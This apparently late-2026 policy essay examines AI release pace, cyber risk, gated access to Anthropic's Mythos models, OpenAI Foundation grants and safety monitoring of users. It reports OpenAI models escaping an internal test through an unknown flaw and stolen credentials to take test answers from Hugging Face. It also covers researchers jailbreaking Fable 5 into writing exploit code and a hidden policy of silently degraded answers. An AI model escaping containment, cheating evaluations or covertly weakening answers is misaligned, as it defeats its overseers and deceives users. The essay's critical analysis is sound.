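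So defenders needed about four months and had at least six before the capability was beyond anyone's control. By this estimate the release was not too fast, but only because the labs and the government held back the strongest versions. If the same model had gone on open sale on April 7, attackers would have had a four-month window. The estimate is also optimistic, because ninety days is a target for competent software makers dealing with a few flaws at a time, and many routers and hospital machines go years without an update.

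Some attacks have to be stopped before a patch exists. In July OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model had broken out of an internal test, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw, and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. There they took the answers to the hacking test they were taking part in. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. That is encouraging about society's defences, but much less so about OpenAI's. However, a technology company with good security staff is better prepared than many targets, and Axios reports that at least two companies were breached.

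Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, its fourth model in seven weeks. OpenAI's newest model in July was GPT-5.6 Sol, and in November the company introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Federal screening of selected models can take up to 30 days, so at Google's pace a second model could easily be ready before officials had finished screening the first.

But the number of launches is a poor measure of danger. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Neon third overall, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Neon probably gave attackers few capabilities they could not already buy, but it did coding work at about half the cost, which lets criminals afford more attacks. The relevant measure is the time between releases that add dangerous capabilities, but nobody keeps an agreed list of those capabilities.

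### Jobs and lawsuits

Evidence of AI's effect on employment is limited. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. It found no such fall among older workers in the same occupations.

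*Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), by the Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory, looked for the same thing in US household survey data and found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. It did find that people aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, a result only just statistically significant. An AI lab has an interest in reporting little harm, but the two studies broadly agree that if AI is hurting anyone's prospects, it is those of people looking for a first job. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology could account for part of the effect. Both studies also predate Mythos and later models, so they can't show how the models of late 2026 are affecting employment.

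Critics also allege a more serious harm, to users. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and Florida had done so in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, in Tech Policy Press, the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The states still have to prove both that the conversations did harm and that the company misled people about the risk. But the suits do show how slowly this kind of defence works. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and the first of these states sued about three and a half years later.

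### The case for releasing early

OpenAI has long defended its pace of release as "iterative deployment." Sam Altman argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one because people and institutions can see what the systems do and adapt while the stakes are still low. If he is right, frequent releases are themselves a safety measure. A lab that worked in secret for two years and then released everything at once would seem more cautious if judged only by its number of launches, but it would give society one chance to react instead of several.

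The argument that gradual release helps society adapt is strong where harm shows up quickly and someone can undo it. Researchers noticed Anthropic's silent filter against copying within days, and Anthropic made it visible. The argument is weaker where people take longer to learn from a harm than the lab takes to release its next model, as with the harms the states allege. It doesn't cover models that nobody outside the lab knows about. OpenAI described the stronger model in the Hugging Face break-in as an internal prototype "never intended for public release", so the public had no chance to adapt to it in small steps. Some outside experts told Nolan that the episode may have reached the level of risk at which OpenAI's policy commits it to pause development. OpenAI had not confirmed this, though it had shut the prototype down and cut off researchers' access.

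In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for calm, which is that people and firms are slow to change how they work, even after a method has been invented and built into products. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners first had to rebuild the factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially in regulated fields where mistakes are dangerous. They point out that although 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

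Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has held up fairly well on jobs so far. ChatGPT has 1 billion users, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), yet the labour market showed only a slight effect by the spring. The AI labs are an exception. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, so at least one kind of firm reorganized in a couple of years. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that software companies are the easy case, because they face few of the legal and physical obstacles that slow hospitals down.

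Narayanan and Kapoor's theory that AI is adopted slowly is least reassuring about security. Attackers don't need the rest of the economy to adopt AI. One group with one model can exploit a flaw the week it learns how, while the defence depends on thousands of organizations installing a fix, which is the kind of slow process the theory describes. Slow adoption gives workers time to adjust, but it leaves system administrators with less time to protect their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor do expect defenders to use AI too, and they want governments to focus on making society resilient rather than on keeping models in few hands, partly because they think restriction concentrates power. Their position is close to OpenAI's, at least in wording.

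### Fire, electricity and AI

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, left research in March 2026 to run AI resilience at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. His essay *Resilience in the age of AI*, published on June 1, compares AI with earlier transformative technologies such as fire and electricity. Fire cooked food but also burned down cities, until people developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, fire departments and building codes. Edison's Pearl Street power station lit part of Manhattan in 1882, and electrocutions and public panic followed. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories and a National Electrical Code eventually made electricity safe enough for a child to flip a switch.

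Zaremba draws the lesson that a technology doesn't make itself safe. OpenAI's early team thought that the task was mainly to align the models, meaning to make them do what people intend. Zaremba still considers that essential but now sees it as one part of a larger job. "There is no way to align fire," he told Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*. The programme starts with four areas:

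- biosecurity, with a preference for defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning;
- cybersecurity, mainly for important organizations that can't afford the defences big companies buy;
- the safety of AI models, including independent bodies to evaluate them;
- AI's effects on young people, at first through independent research.

Zaremba admits that the comparison with fire and electricity fails on speed. Fire safety took millennia to develop and electrical safety took decades, but society has only years to develop protections for AI. The first National Electrical Code came 15 years after the Pearl Street power station opened. At their present rate, the labs would release hundreds of models in that time.

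The comparison with electricity also fails on who funded the protection. Insurers, who had to pay when buildings burned, backed Underwriters Laboratories in its early years. They made money when wiring was safe, whoever had sold it, so they could fail a bad product without losing money. The electrical history is therefore a good argument for resilience but a poor one for having the power company's owner pay for it. Another difference is that nobody could postpone fire. Heath observes that the word "resilience" makes the advance of AI sound inevitable, something to withstand, whereas a handful of companies decide when to release each frontier model.

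### What the foundation pledged and what it granted

The largest figure is the $25 billion that the OpenAI Foundation committed to health and AI resilience combined in October 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked when the foundation would pay this out and got no timeline (*Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, 2026). In March 2026, the foundation promised $1 billion within a year (Beaty, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, 2026).

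The foundation's actual giving started small but grew quickly. In 2025 it granted about $41 million to more than 200 organizations, according to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Critics who predicted that the $1 billion was for show were wrong at least about the approvals.

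Much less of the $25 billion is visibly going to protection against AI. In June Zaremba wrote that the foundation was finalizing "more than $130 million" in resilience grants and would name the recipients soon. That is about half of one percent of the total. Research on jobs and the economy, which the foundation counts as part of the same agenda but runs separately, got $250 million, according to Heath. Medicine got $100 million for Alzheimer's disease and, in September, another $125 million for open scientific data, which Mahajan and Trefethen announced in *Public Data for Health* (2026). On October 1 the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) listed all 163 community nonprofits sharing $50 million. At about that time, the latest news on AI resilience on the foundation's home page was still the June essay. The delay may be innocent, since biosecurity grants take careful vetting,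 but until the foundation names the recipients, outsiders can't tell who is getting the money or how independent they are.

In August, OpenAI the company also funded 14 outside projects to test and challenge ideas from its April policy paper. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) lists recipients including the conservative American Enterprise Institute, the centre-left Progressive Policy Institute and the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

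The premise that labs build or fund the protections is therefore about half right. They build the safeguards inside their own models and are becoming major funders of protections outside them. But others do much of the protecting. Hugging Face stopped the July intruders, software makers write the patches, and courts and state governments are dealing with the chatbots.

### Should the people who profit also pay?

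The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with OpenAI shares and rights to shares worth $167 billion. Of that, $140.2 billion was equity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A 1% rise in OpenAI's value is worth about $1.4 billion to the foundation, more than all the grants it approved in those eight months. The restructuring also gives the foundation extra shares if the company reaches a certain valuation. If the foundation funded a campaign for slower releases, it would risk lowering the value of nearly everything it owns.

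In January 2026, OpenAI's foundation shared all but one of its directors with the company. Orson Aguilar, who helps lead a coalition of more than 60 organizations watching OpenAI, asked whether the foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Because it is legally a public charity, it doesn't have to pay out 5% of its assets a year, as private foundations do. That would come to about $8 billion, and selling enough shares each year would be difficult because most of its wealth is in a single company. In September the foundation added Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, to its board. Such an appointment can bring expertise, but the grants still depend on the company's shares.

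OpenAI regards the link between its success and the nonprofit's funding as a strength. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), who chairs the board, presented the nonprofit's stake in the company as a direct route to major resources and argued that the more the company succeeds, the more there will be to give away. Most people apply the same principle to makers of cars and drugs, who are expected to pay for precautions because they profit from risky products. Critics who demand that labs pay for the disruption they cause can hardly object when a lab starts to do so.

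Critics can object to who chooses the recipients of the money. When nonprofit health insurers in California became for-profit companies in the 1990s, regulators required them to transfer their charitable assets to new foundations with separate boards, such as the California Endowment. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation cites these deals as the model OpenAI abandoned. The principle requires only that the money come from the business, and in these deals it did.

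How much the foundation's possible conflict of interest matters depends on the grant. Cleaner indoor air protects people from a pandemic whoever pays for it, and no plausible result of that work would hurt OpenAI. The conflict matters more for research on young people, because the foundation controls OpenAI, which several states are suing over its treatment of children. A finding that chatbots harm teenagers would help the plaintiffs, as would an evaluator's report that a coming model was unsafe. If the foundation pays for such work and publishes unwelcome results, the suspicion of a conflict will be much weaker.

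There is a little evidence on whether the money silences critics, a worry Oliver Habryka called "opposition-capture". PICO California, a network of community organizers in Aguilar's coalition, won a $450,000 grant. Its director told the Chronicle that the grant had no restrictions on advocacy beyond the usual legal ones, and that PICO would stay in the coalition. One grantee's account, given soon after the award, can't establish whether the grants silence critics. OpenAI's subpoenas alarmed its critics more than its grants did. In a lawsuit with Elon Musk, its lawyers subpoenaed several nonprofits, including some coalition members, for internal communications about their organizing and funding.

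### The employees who asked for a way to slow down

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of competing labs published a joint statement, Pacing the Frontier (2026). One day after publication, it had more than 1,200 signatures. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI as a company endorsed the aim in a statement that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

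The signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical and political means to "deliberately pace" AI that builds better AI. They did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

They are going to the government because a lab that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Each lab therefore keeps going even if all would prefer that everyone slowed down, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. This supports the version of the critics' argument in which incentives produce the outcome without anyone planning it. It also gives every lab an excuse, though an unflattering one, since a company that can't slow down because of competition can't promise to put safety first either. John Schulman, a co-founder of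 OpenAI who now works at another AI company, added in a comment that labs should begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

The letter is at best suggestive evidence that AI is moving faster than society can adapt. Some signatories did say something similar. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, wrote that AI is "progressing at a rate that our society might not be ready for". But the text they all signed is about research inside the labs getting beyond anyone's understanding or control. That risk doesn't depend much on product releases, since a lab could hold back every product for a year and still run it. The signatures show that many well-informed people are worried about the future, but they don't measure how long it takes anyone to patch a server or find a first job.

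The letter does count against one part of the resilience argument, the comparison of AI to fire. Zaremba signed it, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, eight weeks after telling Heath that nobody can align fire. He presumably believes both that society needs better defences and that it may need more time to build them, and those beliefs are compatible. But asking for an international effort to pace AI assumes that people can choose how fast it develops, and the comparison to fire leaves out that choice.

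In September, the state legislators who led the writing of three laws on frontier AI safety said in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that the labs were racing at a "breakneck pace" to build capable systems before solving the problems of alignment and safety. The employees had asked the federal government for tools that might take years to develop, but the legislators called on the labs to agree immediately on a pacing framework among themselves.

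## Does keeping dangerous models for chosen partners concentrate power?

A lab can slow the spread of a dangerous capability by choosing who may use it, without an agreement with its rivals. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos, and the eight months that followed provide the best evidence so far on whether gated release concentrates power.

### Who got Mythos, and who chose them

Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Three were the cloud providers Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and four make chips, devices or network equipment (Nvidia, Broadcom, Apple and Cisco). The others were two security firms, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* says more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical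 software also got access. The partners and these organizations were to use the model for defensive security work. The price was $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover these costs and pledged $4 million to open-source security organizations.

In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organizations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200 (CTV News, *Anthropic Mythos access to grow four-fold to about 200 Glasswing partners*). The new partners included power, water and healthcare providers, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that an attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic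 worked with the US government, security firms and open-source maintainers on the expansion, but it described no way for a rejected organization to appeal.

The criterion makes sense for defence, but it also favours organizations that are already powerful, since few small ones could harm 100 million people by failing (except small software projects whose code is very widely used). Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Its 200 partners were at most about 0.1% of them.

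### The public version and its hidden limit

On June 2, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. On June 9, it released Fable 5 to the public and called the safeguards robust enough. The company later said it had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch, so the work may have been nearly finished on June 2. But *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) noted that the company had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public just over a week before the launch. Nobody outside the company could tell how much the state of the safeguards and the planned share sale each influenced the decision to release.

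Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the new version for partners, are the same underlying model. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers watch for requests about cyberattacks, biology, chemistry or distillation and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' launch report, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions and promised to tell users each time. Testers in an outside bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. The UK government's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test.

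Anthropic had disclosed one more limit in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document that reports its safety tests. If a user seemed to be doing what the company called "frontier LLM development" (an LLM is a large language model), such as building the infrastructure to train large models, Fable 5 would give a deliberately less useful answer without telling the user. The Stimson Center describes this as a safeguard against distillation, but Anthropic's launch announcement lists distillation among the topics where users would see a notice. The difference matters to the critics' case because a company might reasonably resist distillation, which copies its product, but the hidden limit also applied to people building their own models.

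Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect 0.03% of traffic, but any restriction aimed only at people who build frontier models would affect little traffic, because there are very few of them. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own AI research while weakening it for everyone else's. This would be a much milder form of the exclusive access that researchers on AI-enabled coups worry about. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy had greatly strengthened the argument that labs use safety hype to justify monopolistic behaviour.

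Anthropic apologized and promised to make the limit visible. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduced its explanation for hiding it: users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so the company has to make it robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent people. That is plausible as engineering, but it applies just as well to cyberattack and biology, where Anthropic had used visible safeguards from the start despite these drawbacks. Willison welcomed the change but wished Anthropic had dropped the whole category of refusals. Instead, Anthropic would now openly send flagged requests about frontier AI development to Opus 4.8, so rivals would know when they were getting the weaker model but still wouldn't get the better one.

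### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that such an order could also cover customers' internal tools and automated agents if these sent requests to the model or if foreign employees could use them.

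Researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. This is Anthropic's own account, though the company says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

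The government restored access in the same order Anthropic had first granted it. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on June 26 the company was allowed to give Mythos 5 back to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

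In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming work. It promised the government earlier access to new models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, staff to help test them, and a large allocation of computing power. Some of these commitments extended existing cooperation. Bove suggests Anthropic had another reason to be accommodating, since the threat of another shutdown could have complicated its sale of shares.

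A single government letter overrode Anthropic's decisions about access within hours, which counts against the view that gating puts the labs in charge. But control went to a few executive branch officials, who cited national security and the fear that hostile actors could get around the safeguards. Anthropic objected that the government should use such a power only through a transparent process set out in law, and that this order did not meet that standard. Anyone who worries about concentrated power has grounds for the same objection, whatever they think of Anthropic.

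Foreign defenders fared worst. Ten days after announcing that it would admit organizations in more than 15 countries, Anthropic had to cut off all of them, and at the end of June it was still negotiating with the government over when international partners could return. The Stimson Center argues that countries that depend on American models now know Washington can withhold access at will, and may turn to Chinese models instead. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, in the newsletter The Batch, predicts that some will build their own. Either response would reduce American labs' share of power, although critics expect the restriction to increase it.

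Amazon has an unusual number of roles in the affair. It was a launch partner in Glasswing, it sells access to Claude through its cloud business, it builds its own models, and its researchers found the flaw that led to the order. It is now helping Anthropic, Microsoft and Google draft a standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Under the draft, a jailbreak scores higher the more it adds to what existing tools can do, the more kinds of attack it enables, the less skill it takes to use, and the easier it is to find. These criteria are sensible, and Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first. Still, if governments adopt the standard, four large companies will have written the test used to decide when a smaller competitor's model must come off the market. Anthropic has invited others to join the drafting.

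### What the partners gained

Critics argue first that access gives the partners an advantage. A company with Mythos could find the holes in its own systems months before a competitor could. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks also sell security, so they could offer customers protection that a rival without access couldn't match. Neither is known to have won business this way, but security firms outside the programme had reason to worry that they might.

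The model could also have helped partners with work other than security. Anthropic attributes its skill at hacking to a general ability to understand and change complicated software, which any company can use to make products faster. Stripe, a payments company that tested Fable 5 early, reported that the model made a change across 50 million lines of code in one day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Months of exclusive use of such a model could be worth a lot, even to a partner that joined to fix bugs.

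Two facts count against this part of the case. First, the partners include Google, whose frontier models compete with Anthropic's, and Microsoft and Amazon, which also build models. A company that wanted to hoard its advantage would be unlikely to start with them, although Google and Amazon had backed Anthropic as it grew. Second, fixes can also protect people who have no access to the model. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. Once the maintainers patched it, everyone who installed the update was safer. The benefit stays with the partner only when the flaw is in a private system, such as a bank's own software.

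Critics also object that outsiders can't check whether a model is as dangerous as its maker says. This was largely true in April. Anthropic published only totals and a few examples, because a full description of an unpatched flaw would tell attackers how to use it. That is a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy left the public relying on the word of the company selling access.

The claim became easier to check within weeks. AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its cyber ranges, which simulate multi-step attacks. Independent security firms, with a little help from Anthropic, examined 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos had rated as high or critical in severity. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as Mythos had rated them. Flaws also enter public registers, which anyone can read, after they are fixed. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure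 dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to an open-source security mailing list, quotes the dashboard as saying that Anthropic knew of 88 patched flaws with a public record by May 22. But the first outside testers needed Anthropic's permission, and a lab with something to hide could refuse it.

The Stimson Center mainly objects to letting the developer govern access at all. It doesn't accuse Anthropic of malice, but it worries that a less scrupulous company could copy the method and decide who may use AI and what kinds of answers they receive. The hidden limit on AI research supports this argument more strongly than Glasswing does. Anthropic announced Glasswing, named many of the partners and explained its reasons, while users would have learned of the hidden limit only by reading a very long document. Once a company has a system that sorts users and adjusts their answers, it can extend that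 system to a new group with little effort and without notice.

### What the partners fixed

Anthropic's case for gating is that whoever gets a tool like Mythos first has an advantage, so defenders should get it before attackers do. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update six weeks into the programme of the same name, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

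Finding flaws was easier than fixing them. Anthropic had also run its own Mythos scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, which flagged an estimated 6,202 serious flaws. By May 22 the company had reported 530 of these to maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). Across all levels of severity, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to fix, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

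Anthropic gave reasons to expect better. The 90 days usually allowed for a fix had not run out, and Anthropic had probably missed some patches that maintainers released without announcing them. It also conceded that Mythos was adding work to an already overloaded system. Companies fixing their own code were much quicker. Customers of Claude Security, which ran on the publicly available Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

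These numbers support gating, since maintainers were still asking for more time six weeks into the programme. But the organizations that made the best use of the delay had paid security staff. Volunteers who maintain shared code got reports faster than they could act on them, and small companies outside the programme had to wait for other people's patches. A head start therefore helps the strongest defenders most, unless someone funds the rest. The Stimson Center would fund the weaker defenders first.

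### From invitation to application

The first partners were invited, but by December security teams could apply through a Cyber Verification Program and life scientists through a separate one, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The cyber programme also covers less powerful models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The price has fallen to $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost. Users must pass checks and, by default, let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, which raises questions about privacy more than about competition.

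An application process partly addresses this criticism, because a small security firm that could never have claimed to protect 100 million people can now apply. But Anthropic still decides who gets access, and the programme's openness depends on how many applicants it accepts and how quickly.

Anthropic held Mythos back on its own initiative, whereas US officials imposed the tiered release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI has since built GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic's comparison of cybersecurity scores lists it at 61%, against 76.3% for Mythos 5.2, but the two labs' scores come from different tasks, so the gap may mean little. Having two suppliers matters more for the concentration of power. If OpenAI will serve a defender that Anthropic turns away, neither company can decide alone who gets protection. This safeguard would be weaker if both companies applied the same government-approved standard.

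### How long the lead lasts

Keeping a dangerous model for chosen partners concentrates power only until someone outside the group has the same capability. This happens at the latest when an open-weight model with that capability is released, since users can remove its safeguards.

Estimates of the gap between open-weight and proprietary models vary with what people measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that the best open-weight model on December 3, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier in general ability. The research group Epoch AI had estimated the average gap at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026 (*Open-weight models*). Amazon's open model Ergo was 177 days behind by Raschka's measure, so an American agency unwilling to run Chinese software could have to wait nearly six months.

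The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. If these figures are roughly right, gating a model protects against attackers using open-weight models for about twice as long as a lab's general lead lasts. This is better for the public than the reverse, because the protection lasts longer than the lab's commercial advantage.

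In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the Chinese model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated attacks, though neither completed the hardest one. Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out in June. Defenders had roughly seven months, counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview, which was about as capable as Mythos 5 or slightly weaker. Anthropic had predicted on June 2 that many other companies would have such models within six to twelve months, and at least one company had one sooner.

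Anthropic's other restrictions evidently did not prevent this. Fable 5 blocked distillation and Mythos 5 was available only to approved organizations, but the gap between open-weight and leading closed models in cyber capabilities stayed about the same. The restrictions may have slowed Moonshot somewhat, but a critic who believes that restricting access lets a lab lock in its position has to explain why a competitor caught up with the June model before the end of the year.

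The same short gap weakens the case for gating. Tom Uren made this point early, on June 26, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026). The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just warned organizations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren inferred that they believed nobody could keep these capabilities in friendly hands any longer. The debate was not quite moot in June, because no open model would match Mythos 5 for another five months, which gave people time to patch software. But a half-year delay can't protect a hospital that takes two years to update its machines.

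Security patches can also help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks when the fixes were public but had not yet reached users. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers who do this don't need Mythos, because defenders have already found the flaw. Mozilla was among the best-prepared organizations to test the model, so slower ones are presumably more exposed. As gated models help fix more flaws, more patches that attackers can use become public, and how fast users get their updates matters most.

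October also brought a wave of critical software flaws that people in the industry called "Black October". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, a longtime advocate of open models, described it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialize (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026). He noted reports that emergency response teams were strained, but thought the strain might be a sign that the system was working, with more people and money going into repairs. We would expect a surge in disclosures whether defenders or attackers were finding old flaws, so the surge alone can't show whether Glasswing's head start was long enough.

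One objection to treating the gap as reassurance is that approved organizations keep getting newer models. By the time an open model matched Mythos 5, they could use Mythos 5.2, which scored 89.6% on Anthropic's test of whether a model can rediscover known flaws, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. Nobody keeps any one capability to themselves for long, but organizations with access can stay about half a year ahead of everyone else for as long as the lab keeps its lead. The public should want criminals to be behind, but this also puts university researchers and small software companies at a lasting disadvantage, which faster AI progress would make worse.

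Kimi's arrival also gives outsiders a way to test Anthropic's motives. The company restricted Mythos-level hacking skills because attackers didn't have them, but anyone with enough computing power can now download something comparable. Anthropic could fairly reply that running a huge open model takes more money and expertise than opening an account, so a safeguard on a cheap public service still stops some criminals. That argument weakens as open models become cheaper to run. If Fable 5 still refuses in late 2027 to do security work that free models do readily, it will be harder to believe that safety is the reason.

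## Do safety checks on users amount to surveillance?

An AI lab can keep a dangerous model away from most people by choosing its customers. If it sells the model to everyone, it has to find dangerous users by examining what people type or checking who they are. Critics call this surveillance. Whether a check gives someone information to use against people depends on what the company collects, how long it keeps the data, who sees it and what they can do to the user. A check can be surveillance and still be worth having, and most people already tolerate some surveillance, such as speed cameras.

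AI labs would hold a lot of personal information even without a safety programme, because they may store customers' conversations to fix problems or train models. Safety checks give employees a reason to read conversations that would otherwise go unread, and lead companies to ask for information they wouldn't otherwise have, such as a passport or a photo of the user's face.

### From a flag to a police referral

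OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company looks for users who may be planning violence:

1. Software scans conversations and behaviour for warning signs. Some of it is AI that reasons about the text, and some of it compares files with lists of known harmful material.
2. A trained employee reads the flagged conversation in context and dismisses the flag, acts on a broken rule or passes the case on.
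3. If the user broke a serious rule, OpenAI closes the account, looks for the person's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.
4. Investigators take a closer look at cases that could end in real harm, with help from mental health and behavioural experts when a case is difficult.
5. If they conclude that someone poses an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

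Safety checks on users are surveillance. People tell chatbots things they would tell few humans, OpenAI's staff can read those things, and the consequences for the user range from a lost account to an arrest. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, but it can keep the text longer for legal or security reasons. Anthropic may keep conversations that break its rules for up to two years, and the scores its safety software gave them for up to seven years.

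Banks also watch their customers and report suspicious ones, but legislators decided what banks must report. The law also requires most of OpenAI's reports, because US law obliges online services to report the child sexual abuse material they find. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, some of which may concern the same user. The reports may include details of the user, and they go to a national clearing house, which passes them to the police. But OpenAI writes its own criteria for reporting threats of violence and can change them at any time.

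### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, including six children, and then herself. About 25 others were injured. Within two weeks, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police.

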